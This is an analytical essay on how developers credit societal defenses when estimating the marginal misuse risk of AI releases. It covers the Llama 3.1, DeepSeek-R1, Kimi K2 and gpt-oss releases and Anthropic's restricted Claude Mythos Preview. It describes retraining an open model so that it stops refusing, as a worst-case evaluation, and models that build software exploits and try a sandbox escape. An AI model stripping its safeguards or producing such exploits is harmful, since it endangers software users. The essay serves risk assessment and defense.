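# Counting Society's Defenses When Deciding Whether an AI Model Is Safe to Release

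## What it means to count a defense when judging a release

The developer of a new AI model usually judges whether it is safe enough to release, sometimes with help from a government institute or an outside evaluator. This involves testing what the model can do, working out how a criminal or a careless user could use those abilities to cause harm, and estimating how much harm would follow. The amount of harm depends partly on defenses outside the model. Scam emails do less damage where mail filters catch most of them, and a model that helps someone plan a biological attack does less damage if DNA suppliers check what their customers order or if hospitals already have a vaccine.

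Societal defenses are protections that work outside the model and outside the developer's control. Crediting a defense means lowering a risk estimate because one expects the defense to stop or reduce the harm. Engineers in older industries routinely do something similar. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they separate inherent risk, the level before any protection, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards, and measure both against a stable background. This is harder for AI developers because they do not run the defenses they credit, and the model itself may change how well those defenses work.

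### Open-weight, hosted and restricted release

A trained model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download. In a hosted release, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. A restricted release gives access only to selected users, often so that defenders can work with the model before attackers can. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, lists intermediate options such as staged release, access for vetted researchers and controlled download for approved users.

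These forms of release differ most in whether the developer can withdraw the model. A company that hosts a model can make it unavailable very quickly, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, but it can't take back weights it has published. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that users can keep sharing copies even if the developer objects. A leak can also turn a restricted release into an open one. In early 2023, Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model on request, and someone leaked them online a week later, according to Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*.

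Open-weight release also removes most of the developer's own protections. The developer can no longer watch for abuse or close an account, and people who have the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A risk estimate for an open-weight model therefore depends much more on society's defenses.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Kapoor and colleagues, 25 researchers from universities, companies and civil society, argued that the right quantity to estimate is marginal risk, the risk a release adds compared with a baseline of what people could already do without it. If a language model recites accurate facts about dangerous viruses that people can already find with a web search, it adds little risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence, uses nearly the same definition and warns that marginal risk is hard to estimate because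 a model's effects after release depend so much on circumstances.

The risk a release adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of attempts at some crime succeed without AI, 2.8% succeed with a rival's model that is already on the internet, and 3% would succeed with the new model. The release adds 2 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only 0.2 compared with the world as it is. Both figures are correct, but a developer that always uses the smaller one can contribute to a steady rise in risk, because small additions accumulate over many releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if the baseline may include models that competitors are expected to release, each company can use the others' expected recklessness to justify its own. It also calls for absolute figures, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks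 is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues break the estimate into six steps adapted from threat modeling in computer security. They apply these steps to two misuses, automatically finding weaknesses in software and making sexual images of real people without their consent.

The first step is to define the specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Researchers who write about "cyber risk" often group finding software flaws with writing malware, though the two need separate analyses.

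The second step is to estimate how large the risk already is without open models. People had long used Photoshop to fake sexual images, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques. Attackers also had automated tools for finding software flaws well before language models existed.

Step three reviews existing defenses. Defenses against software attacks were fairly strong. Organizations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, run the same flaw-finding tools on their own systems, and pay outsiders who report problems. There was much less defense against faked images. The software ran on ordinary consumer devices and had already spread widely, so the main defense left was for online platforms to take the images down.

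Step four is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given that starting point. Sometimes they duplicate what is already available, and sometimes an existing defense still works. A mail filter, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. The image case came out differently because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person, producing the images took little skill, and several real incidents had followed. For software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models.

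In step five, the analyst has to predict how easy it will be to defend against new risks. Defenders might use language models to extend the tools that test software for faults, or to explain what a suspicious file does. Legislators had proposed penalties for faked sexual images, though Kapoor and colleagues doubted how effective the penalties would be in anonymous and encrypted channels.

Step six is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. The assumptions in the software case were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and pay to use them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved.

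Under this analysis, open models added little risk in finding software flaws and considerable risk in faked images. Both conclusions date from February 2024, and the assumptions behind the first now look more doubtful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated that AI systems of that time raised risk above the baseline in seven of nine attack scenarios. Those estimates are tentative and cover AI in general, open or closed, so they do not overturn the earlier finding, but they do show how quickly an entry under step six can become outdated.

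Steps three and five both concern defenses and are easy to confuse. Step three covers existing defenses, which work on the day of release. An analyst can count them, test them and look up how often they have failed. Step five covers expected defenses, which are planned, promised or merely likely. Kapoor and colleagues are right that an estimate is incomplete without these, since people do respond to new threats. But their framework has no rule for how much an expected defense should count, or for how to treat the months before it arrives.

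Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. For example, a biosecurity study by Gopal and colleagues mentioned existing immunity and the scarcity of people able to assemble an influenza virus, but left out controls on raw materials and on benchtop DNA synthesizers. It also proposed legal liability and insurance for the future, without evidence that either would work. Kapoor and colleagues caution that studies with such gaps fail to demonstrate added risk, but don't show that there is none. A developer who claims that a defense makes a release safe should have to meet the same standard.

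### The arithmetic of a defense

A simple formula makes the effect of a defense visible:

marginal risk = attempts × (success chance with the model − success chance without it) × (1 − share stopped by defenses) × harm

"Success chance" means the chance that an attempt would succeed if the defense were absent. The formula condenses approaches that risk analysts already use. The uplift model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calculates risk as the expected number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success, then subtracts the risk without the AI assistant from the risk with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same factors but splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker.

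In an invented example, attackers make 10 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success without the model and 3% with it, and each success does 1,000 units of harm. With no defense, the marginal risk is 10 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 200 units a year. A defense that stops 80% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed reduces it to 40.

That second figure assumes that the defense works as well against people who have the model as against people who do not. Suppose instead that the model also helps its users past the defense, so that it stops only 60% of them. The formula now needs a separate share for each group:

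marginal risk = attempts × harm × [chance with the model × (1 − share stopped with it) − chance without the model × (1 − share stopped without it)]

| Invented case | Yearly harm without the model | Yearly harm with the model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Defense stops 80% of everyone | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Defense stops 80% without the model, 60% with it | 20 | 120 | 100 |

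The marginal risk is 100, two and a half times what a developer would report after testing the defense only against people without the model. Using 60% in the simple formula gives 80, which is still too low, because it applies the weaker defense to the baseline group too and so overstates the harm that would occur without the model.

A release can weaken a defense in two ways. The model may show users how to get around it, or it may produce so many attempts that the people running the defense cannot keep up. Kapoor and colleagues feared that the volume of AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police units that investigate them. For each stage of an attack, Murray and colleagues ask experts in interviews which of a model's abilities help overcome the existing defenses and which defenses would hold however capable the model became. The answers are still opinions, but the method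 at least ensures that the question gets asked.

A defense can also be counted twice. Murray and colleagues draw their baseline figures largely from historical records, and the attackers in those records already faced filters, patches and police. If the 1% and 3% in the example came from such records, they would already reflect the 80% defense, and applying it again would wrongly cut the marginal risk from 200 to 40.

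The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, which is doubtful. People may be more likely to try if they see a better chance of success, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture this. The cyber scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggest that AI raises the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage they do, and that no single factor dominates. If the release in the example raised attempts from 10 to 15 a year, and the defense still stopped 80% of all attempts, the marginal risk would be 70 instead of 40.

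### Where a defense acts

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the development of an AI capability to its spread among users, its harmful use, an initial harm, and then the wider impact. Developers can intervene at the first two links by changing what they build and who gets it. Societal defenses act on later links, and Bernardi and colleagues sort them by the link they interrupt, which gives a way to place each defense within the formula.

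Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, so it mostly lowers the number of attempts. Defense, used here in a narrower sense than in the rest of this debate, lowers the chance that a harmful use does its initial damage, which raises the share of attempts stopped. Remedy limits the consequences after that damage, which lowers the harm per success. In the running example, a criminal uses AI to write personalized fraudulent emails to a company's staff in order to steal secrets. The company can practice avoidance by keeping staff contact details out of reach, defense by training employees to recognize such messages and limiting who may open sensitive files, and remedy by planting false documents among the real ones so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them.

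Software patching is defense in this scheme, since it closes the hole before an intruder gets in. Screening DNA orders fits best under avoidance, because it denies an attacker a material the attack requires, though an analyst who counts the order as the attempt could call it defense. Vaccines and treatments given after an outbreak starts are remedies, while vaccines given beforehand act earlier, by preventing infections. Bernardi and colleagues allow for this ambiguity and advise choosing one harm of interest and classifying everything else in relation to it.

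The placement matters when an estimate credits several defenses at once. If two defenses in a row each stop 80% of what reaches them, together they let through 4%, and the marginal risk in the example drops to 8 units. If the model weakens both to 60%, they let through 16% of its users, and the marginal risk is 44. An estimate that missed this weakening would understate the marginal risk more than fivefold. Layered defenses protect well when they fail for unrelated reasons, but a capable model could help an attacker get past several of them.

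### Three kinds of credit

Developers and governments can credit a defense on quite different grounds, and the grounds decide what evidence they owe.

Counting an existing defense requires evidence of how well it performs now. That evidence should show how much the defense stops, how much of the relevant activity it covers, and whether it still works against people using the new model. Evidence on the last point is most likely to be missing, because existing records predate the model.

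Credit for an expected defense should be reduced to reflect the chance that it arrives late or not at all. In the invented example, suppose that the 80% defense does not exist yet and has an even chance of being in place throughout the coming year. The expected marginal risk is then 120, halfway between 200 and 40. If the defense is certain to come but only after a year, the marginal risk is the full 200 for the first year. The form of release matters a great deal because a company can withdraw a model it hosts if the defense fails to appear, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

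Bernardi and colleagues give some reasons for caution about such forecasts. They define resilience as a society's capacity to identify risks, choose responses, put those responses in place and check whether they work. Any of these steps can stall for lack of public understanding, competent institutions or cooperation between countries. They give the example of smoking, whose dangers were widely understood for decades before societies acted on them. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says stronger defenses could keep marginal risk low even as models become more helpful to attackers. This is possible, but defenses would have to improve a lot. If a better model doubled the gap in success chances from 2 points to 4, the share of attempts getting past the defense would have to halve, from 20% to 10%, to keep the marginal risk at 40.

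Crediting a defense that the release itself creates is a different case, because the baseline doesn't include that defense. The usual claim is that defenders will use the released model too. Such a defense can in principle make marginal risk negative. In the example, the model triples the success chance, so marginal risk is negative only if the share of attempts getting through falls to less than a third of its old level. The defense would have to go from stopping 80% of attempts to stopping more than 93.3%.

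For this kind of credit to be legitimate, the release has to cause the defense. For example, a developer might release the model in the same year that a government introduces the 80% defense for its own reasons. Yearly harm was 100 before either event and is 60 afterwards. The developer might correctly claim that the world has become safer since the release, but yearly harm would have been 20 without the release.

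Kapoor and colleagues note that the baseline can also be another form of release. Suppose that defenders with access to the model could raise the share of attacks stopped from 80% to 90%. Under an open-weight release, attackers have the model too, so yearly harm is 30 and the marginal risk is 10. Under a restricted release that keeps the model from attackers, the same improvement in defense lowers yearly harm to 10, compared with a baseline of 20. If the restricted release is used as the baseline instead, the open-weight release should be credited only with the help it gives to defenders whom the restricted release would have left out.

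## How open-weight releases of 2024 and 2025 accounted for existing defenses

Between July 2024 and August 2025, two American companies, Meta and OpenAI, and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, each published the weights of a language model that was among the most capable anyone could download at the time. Each company also published a technical paper, and these papers are the main public record of how the companies judged the risk. All four compared the new model with something else, usually another model or a web search, but wrote much less about the filters, patches, laws and laboratory controls that a malicious user would run into.

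### How earlier studies of misuse scored

Researchers outside the companies had often neglected these defenses too. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies against their six steps, giving each study a full mark, a partial mark or no mark for each step. On existing defenses, one study earned a full mark, three earned a partial mark and three earned none. Scores for evidence of marginal risk were slightly lower, with one full mark, two partial marks and four studies earning none.

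Several of the low-scoring studies mentioned a defense. Musser's study of propaganda referred to the efforts of social media companies but did not examine whether those efforts worked. Hazell's study of scam emails written for a particular victim discussed some defenses but did not analyze how well email services already stop such messages. Lakatos's study of faked sexual images did not examine existing technical or legal defenses.

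The study that received full marks, by Thiel and colleagues, was about computer-generated images of child abuse. They described the laws against such material and the databases that platforms use to recognize known images. As a baseline, they found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they analyzed was photorealistic and computer-generated. They explained that a surge of lifelike fakes would strain existing defenses because moderators would have to sift through the fakes to find images of real children.

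### Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in three sizes, the largest with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a controlled experiment that tested whether the models helped people plan chemical and biological attacks. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious attack plan. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. All teams could use the internet, and all but the control teams also had Llama models that could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Specialists scored each plan on four stages of an attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it.

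Teams with Llama did not score significantly better than the control teams. This held when Meta analyzed chemical and biological scenarios separately, and when it analyzed the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models separately. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely or more dangerous.

This result is hard to evaluate. Meta ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. But its account doesn't give the number of teams or the size of the difference between them, so readers can't tell how large an effect the experiment might have missed.

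This experiment accounted for existing defenses through its scoring. Teams had to plan around restrictions on dangerous materials, and the specialists judged how well each plan would avoid detection, so a team that ignored these obstacles would presumably have lost points. The scores reflect what the specialists believed about such controls in 2024. Meta did not test those beliefs or estimate how many attackers the controls would stop.

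For hacking, Meta recruited 62 of its own employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each person tried one hacking exercise with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and the largest Llama model. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* that the model did not significantly improve success rates and had only marginal benefits for novices. Everyone used the model second, so any effect of practice should have made the model look more helpful.

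Wan and colleagues cautioned that success varied so much from person to person that the study could detect only large effects. This limitation is serious when a few successes are enough to cause the harm. In the previous section's invented example, a model raised the chance of success from 1% to 3%. A group of 31 people would then average 0.31 successes without the model and 0.93 with it, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a tripling of the risk.

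Other uplift studies from this period had similar results and limits. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 groups plan biological attacks with or without a language model and found no significant difference. The models tested dated from the summer of 2023. According to the same paper, these earlier studies lacked well-defined criteria for what would count as uplift.

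Meta also compared Llama with other models. In one test, each model tried to persuade a victim, played by another language model, to compromise their own security. Human graders gave the largest Llama model an average of 2.62 on a five-point scale of persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for Mixtral 8x22b, an open model. Wan and colleagues concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk to third parties than existing alternatives. The simulation had no mail filter, so it can rank the models but can't show how many messages would reach a real person.

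The protections that Wan and colleagues did name were mostly Meta's own filtering programs, along with monitoring by the cloud companies hosting the model. Meta found that one of these filters, Llama Guard 3, cut rule-breaking responses by 65% on average across its benchmarks. But the filter is a separate program, and someone who downloads the weights to do harm can leave it out. Monitoring by hosts is closer to a societal defense, since Meta doesn't control it, but Meta did not estimate how many attackers would choose a monitored service over their own machines. Wan and colleagues also pointed out that defenders could use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses in their networks, but they made no estimate of that either.

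### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper comparing it to OpenAI's closed model o1, mainly on mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning, to show that R1 had caught up with a leading closed model. DeepSeek published no estimate of misuse risk with the release, named no societal defense and made no comparison with web search. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, added safety tests comparing R1 with other companies' models, but by then people had been downloading the weights for eight months.

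A risk estimate would have needed to address the same abilities that DeepSeek was advertising. Using R1 as an illustration, Tse and colleagues argue that better reasoning makes misuse more feasible in practice if users can still get around a model's refusals.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its first report on the model included safety tests, unlike DeepSeek's in January. Moonshot tested K2 and open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba with a range of hostile prompts and compared how often each model responded safely. It did not estimate how much more K2 would help a malicious user than a web search would, and it named no defense outside the model.

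Refusal rates are weak evidence of safety for an open-weight release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests examine only the published version, while a determined attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing. The comparison between K2 and its rivals shows which model is safer when people use it unmodified, but people who retrain a model are a greater worry.

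### gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure what a determined attacker could get out of gpt-oss before the company released it in August 2025. They retrained the larger of its two versions until it almost never refused a harmful request, then trained one copy further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

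OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that such retraining could not bring the model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, OpenAI uses "High" for a model that gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating known biological threats.

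OpenAI based the first answer mainly on a comparison with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In additional tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models performed about equally on average. In hacking, gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without help.

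The second answer came from comparing the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated version of R1, and with Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but often by a small margin, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. They did not retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. This strengthens their conclusion that it added little.

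The baseline for comparison changed while OpenAI was still working on gpt-oss. When SecureBio made its assessment, R1-0528 was the strongest open model available, and the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. The case that gpt-oss added little therefore relied partly on models that other companies had published only weeks before, and the developer of one of them, Kimi K2, had published no uplift estimate. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds, because small additions can accumulate over a series of releases.

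Neither OpenAI document counts a societal defense as reducing risk. The company told developers who build on gpt-oss that they may need to add their own safeguards, but it did not lower its risk estimate to reflect them. It also asked outside reviewers for recommendations on its retraining method, received 22 and acted on 11. The recommendations it lists concern the assumed attacker, the tests and the training, and none covers how a defense outside the model would change the result.

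Two details come close to testing or crediting a societal defense. Wallace and colleagues calculated that the model would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises, and wrote that so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. This argument relies on targets noticing repeated failures, which is a societal defense, but the paper doesn't estimate how often they would. SecureBio's work also included what OpenAI calls "agent-based fragment and screening challenges." If these involved getting DNA orders past a supplier's checks, they tested a model against a named defense. OpenAI reported no separate result for them, only that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528 and worse than o3 across SecureBio's tasks.

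Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. They call for investment in technologies that make society more resilient to biological and cyber threats. OpenAI thus treated societal defenses as necessary for later releases but did not rely on them for this one.

### Did any of the four count a defense?

| Release | Compared with | Defenses named | Was a societal defense quantified? |
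|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Internet access, for weapons planning and hacking; open and closed models, for persuasion and other tests | Meta's filters; monitoring by hosts; restrictions on materials and detection, as obstacles in the planning exercise | No, only Meta's own filter |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | o1 and other models, on general ability | None | No |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Other open models, on responses to hostile prompts | None | No |
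| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Three open models and o3, after retraining for misuse | Safeguards added by other developers; detection of repeated hacking attempts, in one remark | No |

None of the four companies lowered a risk estimate by a stated amount to account for societal defenses. Meta and OpenAI compared their models with what people could already use, and the two Chinese companies did not estimate misuse risk at all. Under the scoring that Kapoor and colleagues used, Meta might earn partial credit for existing defenses and the others little or none. Meta and OpenAI would do much better on evidence of marginal risk, where most of the earlier studies had scored badly.

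Leaving a defense out is often the cautious choice. In the running example, marginal risk was 200 units a year without any defense and 40 with a defense that stopped 80% of attempts, so a developer that ignores the defense reports 200. OpenAI's approach was similarly cautious because it assessed what the model could do without assuming that society's defenses would reduce the harm.

Comparing a new model's capabilities with an older rival's can miss differences in how well existing defenses work against each. Suppose that, without defenses, attackers have a 3% chance of success with either model. With 10 attempts a year and 1,000 units of harm per success, each model leads to 300 units of harm a year, and the new model appears to add nothing. Suppose also that an existing defense stops 80% of the attempts made with the rival but only 60% of those made with the new model, because the new model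 is better at getting around it. Releasing the new model then doubles the yearly harm from 60 units to 120, even though the two models tie on every capability test.

A developer would need to test both models against the defense itself to learn whether one is better at evading it. Meta's planning exercise partly did this, since its score included avoiding detection. The biology benchmarks that OpenAI reported individually mostly test knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, so they would not reveal that a model was unusually good at evading controls.

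### Two policies from the same period

Government and company policy relied on similar comparisons. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 came out. The agency measured open models by their marginal risk. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them but did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, collect evidence and keep the ability to act. The NTIA counted help for cyber defenders among the benefits of open weights, but did not estimate how many attacks that help would stop.

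The NTIA's recommendation relies on an expected defense, the government's ability to notice a danger and respond in time. This is plausible for hosted models, because a company can withdraw a model once the evidence arrives. Once a model's weights are public, evidence about it can only improve the decision about the next one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that American and British government bodies have recognized restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but there is still no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

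In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. The policy covers only catastrophic outcomes, such as a large biological attack, that people could not already bring about with existing tools. Meta committed to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable such an outcome, and not to release one that would significantly help someone achieve it. In both cases, it would first look for safeguards to reduce the risk.

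The framework also requires that the effects of an outcome be immediate or impossible to remedy, which implicitly counts societal defenses. If authorities could contain the damage with treatments or emergency measures, the outcome may fall outside the policy. Available remedies therefore affect which risks Meta examines, even before it tests a model. Meta did not say how reliable a remedy would have to be, so an outbreak that a vaccine could contain might be excluded even if nobody had checked how quickly the vaccine would reach people.

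### The gap between open and closed models now

These release analyses are out of date, because the models they cleared are no longer near the frontier and the comparisons they relied on have become less reassuring. Zhang writes that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests and matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Epoch published a newer estimate in May 2026, with a headline figure of four months.

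A short lag between closed and open models weakens OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss. OpenAI could point to o3, a closed model that was stronger than gpt-oss in most tests and still below High. But by July 2025, before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open models follow six months to a year behind, and if their biological skills keep pace with their general ability, they would have reached that level between January and July 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. On the same assumptions, open models would match Opus 4.6 between August 2026 and February 2027.

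Developers still use rival open models as the baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether its open model Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was a significant outlier, yet concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but showing that neither helps requires a group that works without either model and enough participants to detect a difference.

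Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations of open models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools and closed models. They propose a framework that sets scrutiny according to a model's distance from the closed frontier, from light checks for models well behind it to the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for any that surpass it. The release threshold also depends on society's resilience, so the same model could be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another. None of the four companies gave defenses such a formal role, though the framework has no formula for how much a given defense should count. Z.ai, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in 2026 until selected security partners had evaluated the model.

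## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted release to give software defenders time

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners joined, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own programs and in open-source code that others depend on. Anthropic subsidized the work with usage credits and donations.

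Software patching was central to Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview, though it was barely discussed in the open-weight releases of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic judged that defenders could not yet keep up with such a model, so it did not count on patching to make a release safe and instead restricted the release to give them a head start.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's first reason for restricting the release was a jump in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found thousands of serious flaws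 that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Anthropic employees with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. Anthropic argued that many flaws had survived because few people had the expertise to find and use them. That scarcity was an unplanned defense, and the new model weakened it.

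The second reason was to give defenders time. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long, including some who might not release them carefully. At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The company also lacked safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less capable Opus model first.

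Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers. They compare the models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had worried they would, but they are now a standard part of defense. Until the industry adjusts, however, attackers could have the advantage if developers release such models carelessly.

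The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the program a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, withholding it achieved little, because attackers could already use something as good. Anthropic acknowledges that publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. There is better evidence that Mythos surpasses other models at turning flaws into attacks, as in the Firefox test, though Anthropic ran that test itself and on only one program. Anthropic also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

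### From discovery to installation

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install a fix, and several people have to act before that happens. In Anthropic's open-source work, the model first produces a list of suspected flaws. Anthropic sends some of them to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report, which goes to the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Some maintainers ask for findings before this check, and Anthropic sends those directly.

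The maintainers then have to understand the problem, write and test a fix, and publish a new version, which everyone who runs the program has to install. To allow time for this, Anthropic follows the industry's usual convention and waits 90 days after discovery before publishing the details of a flaw. If the maintainers release a fix within that time, it publishes them about 45 days after the fix comes out.

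Firefox shows how fast the process can go when one organization controls most of it. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had experimented with AI code audits for several years, but false alarms made them impractical at scale. It began a much more intensive search in February 2026, and work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. It announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that first trial.

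Mozilla also had to confirm and fix the flaws that the model found. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a system in which the model had to write a test reproducing each suspected flaw, which removed most false alarms. Staff then discarded duplicates, ranked the remaining flaws and passed them to engineers, who wrote and reviewed the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla shipped about 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total also includes fixes for flaws that Mozilla found by other means or that outsiders reported.

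Mozilla concluded that AI could remove an advantage attackers have had, which is that they could spend months of skilled labor looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed. If machines can find every flaw a skilled person can, defenders can find them cheaply too, and Mozilla believes that the number of flaws in a program like Firefox is finite. This argument is strongest for software with enough staff to fix 271 flaws in one release. Mozilla also acknowledges that AI-written code could make programs too complex for people to understand, which would undermine the argument even for Firefox.

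The trial also tested an existing defense. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process that limits what a malicious page can reach. Mozilla had earlier redesigned part of the browser to block one route out of the sandbox, and its logs showed the model trying that route many times and failing. This result covers only one defense in one program, but Meta and OpenAI had published almost no evidence from testing a named defense against the new model itself.

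Mozilla's figures count fixes that it shipped, which users still have to install. The company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix comes out, to protect people who are slow to update. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. This gap is dangerous because an attacker can study a fix to learn what it repaired. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build attacks on flaws that were known but not yet widely patched.

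### Which stage is slowest

Most software has no team like Mozilla's. The May installment of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the program's first weeks. Anthropic did not give the total number of these flaws that the partners had fixed. It does publish such figures for its own search of open-source projects, on a public dashboard. Alan Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard on a security mailing list the day after it appeared, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Those early figures can be compared with Anthropic's (2026) figures from November 2, more than five months later.

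| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figure for suspected flaws covers Mythos Preview alone, while the November figure covers all Claude models, so the growth in the first row is only approximate. The totals are cumulative, and the November count includes only flaws found since November 2025.

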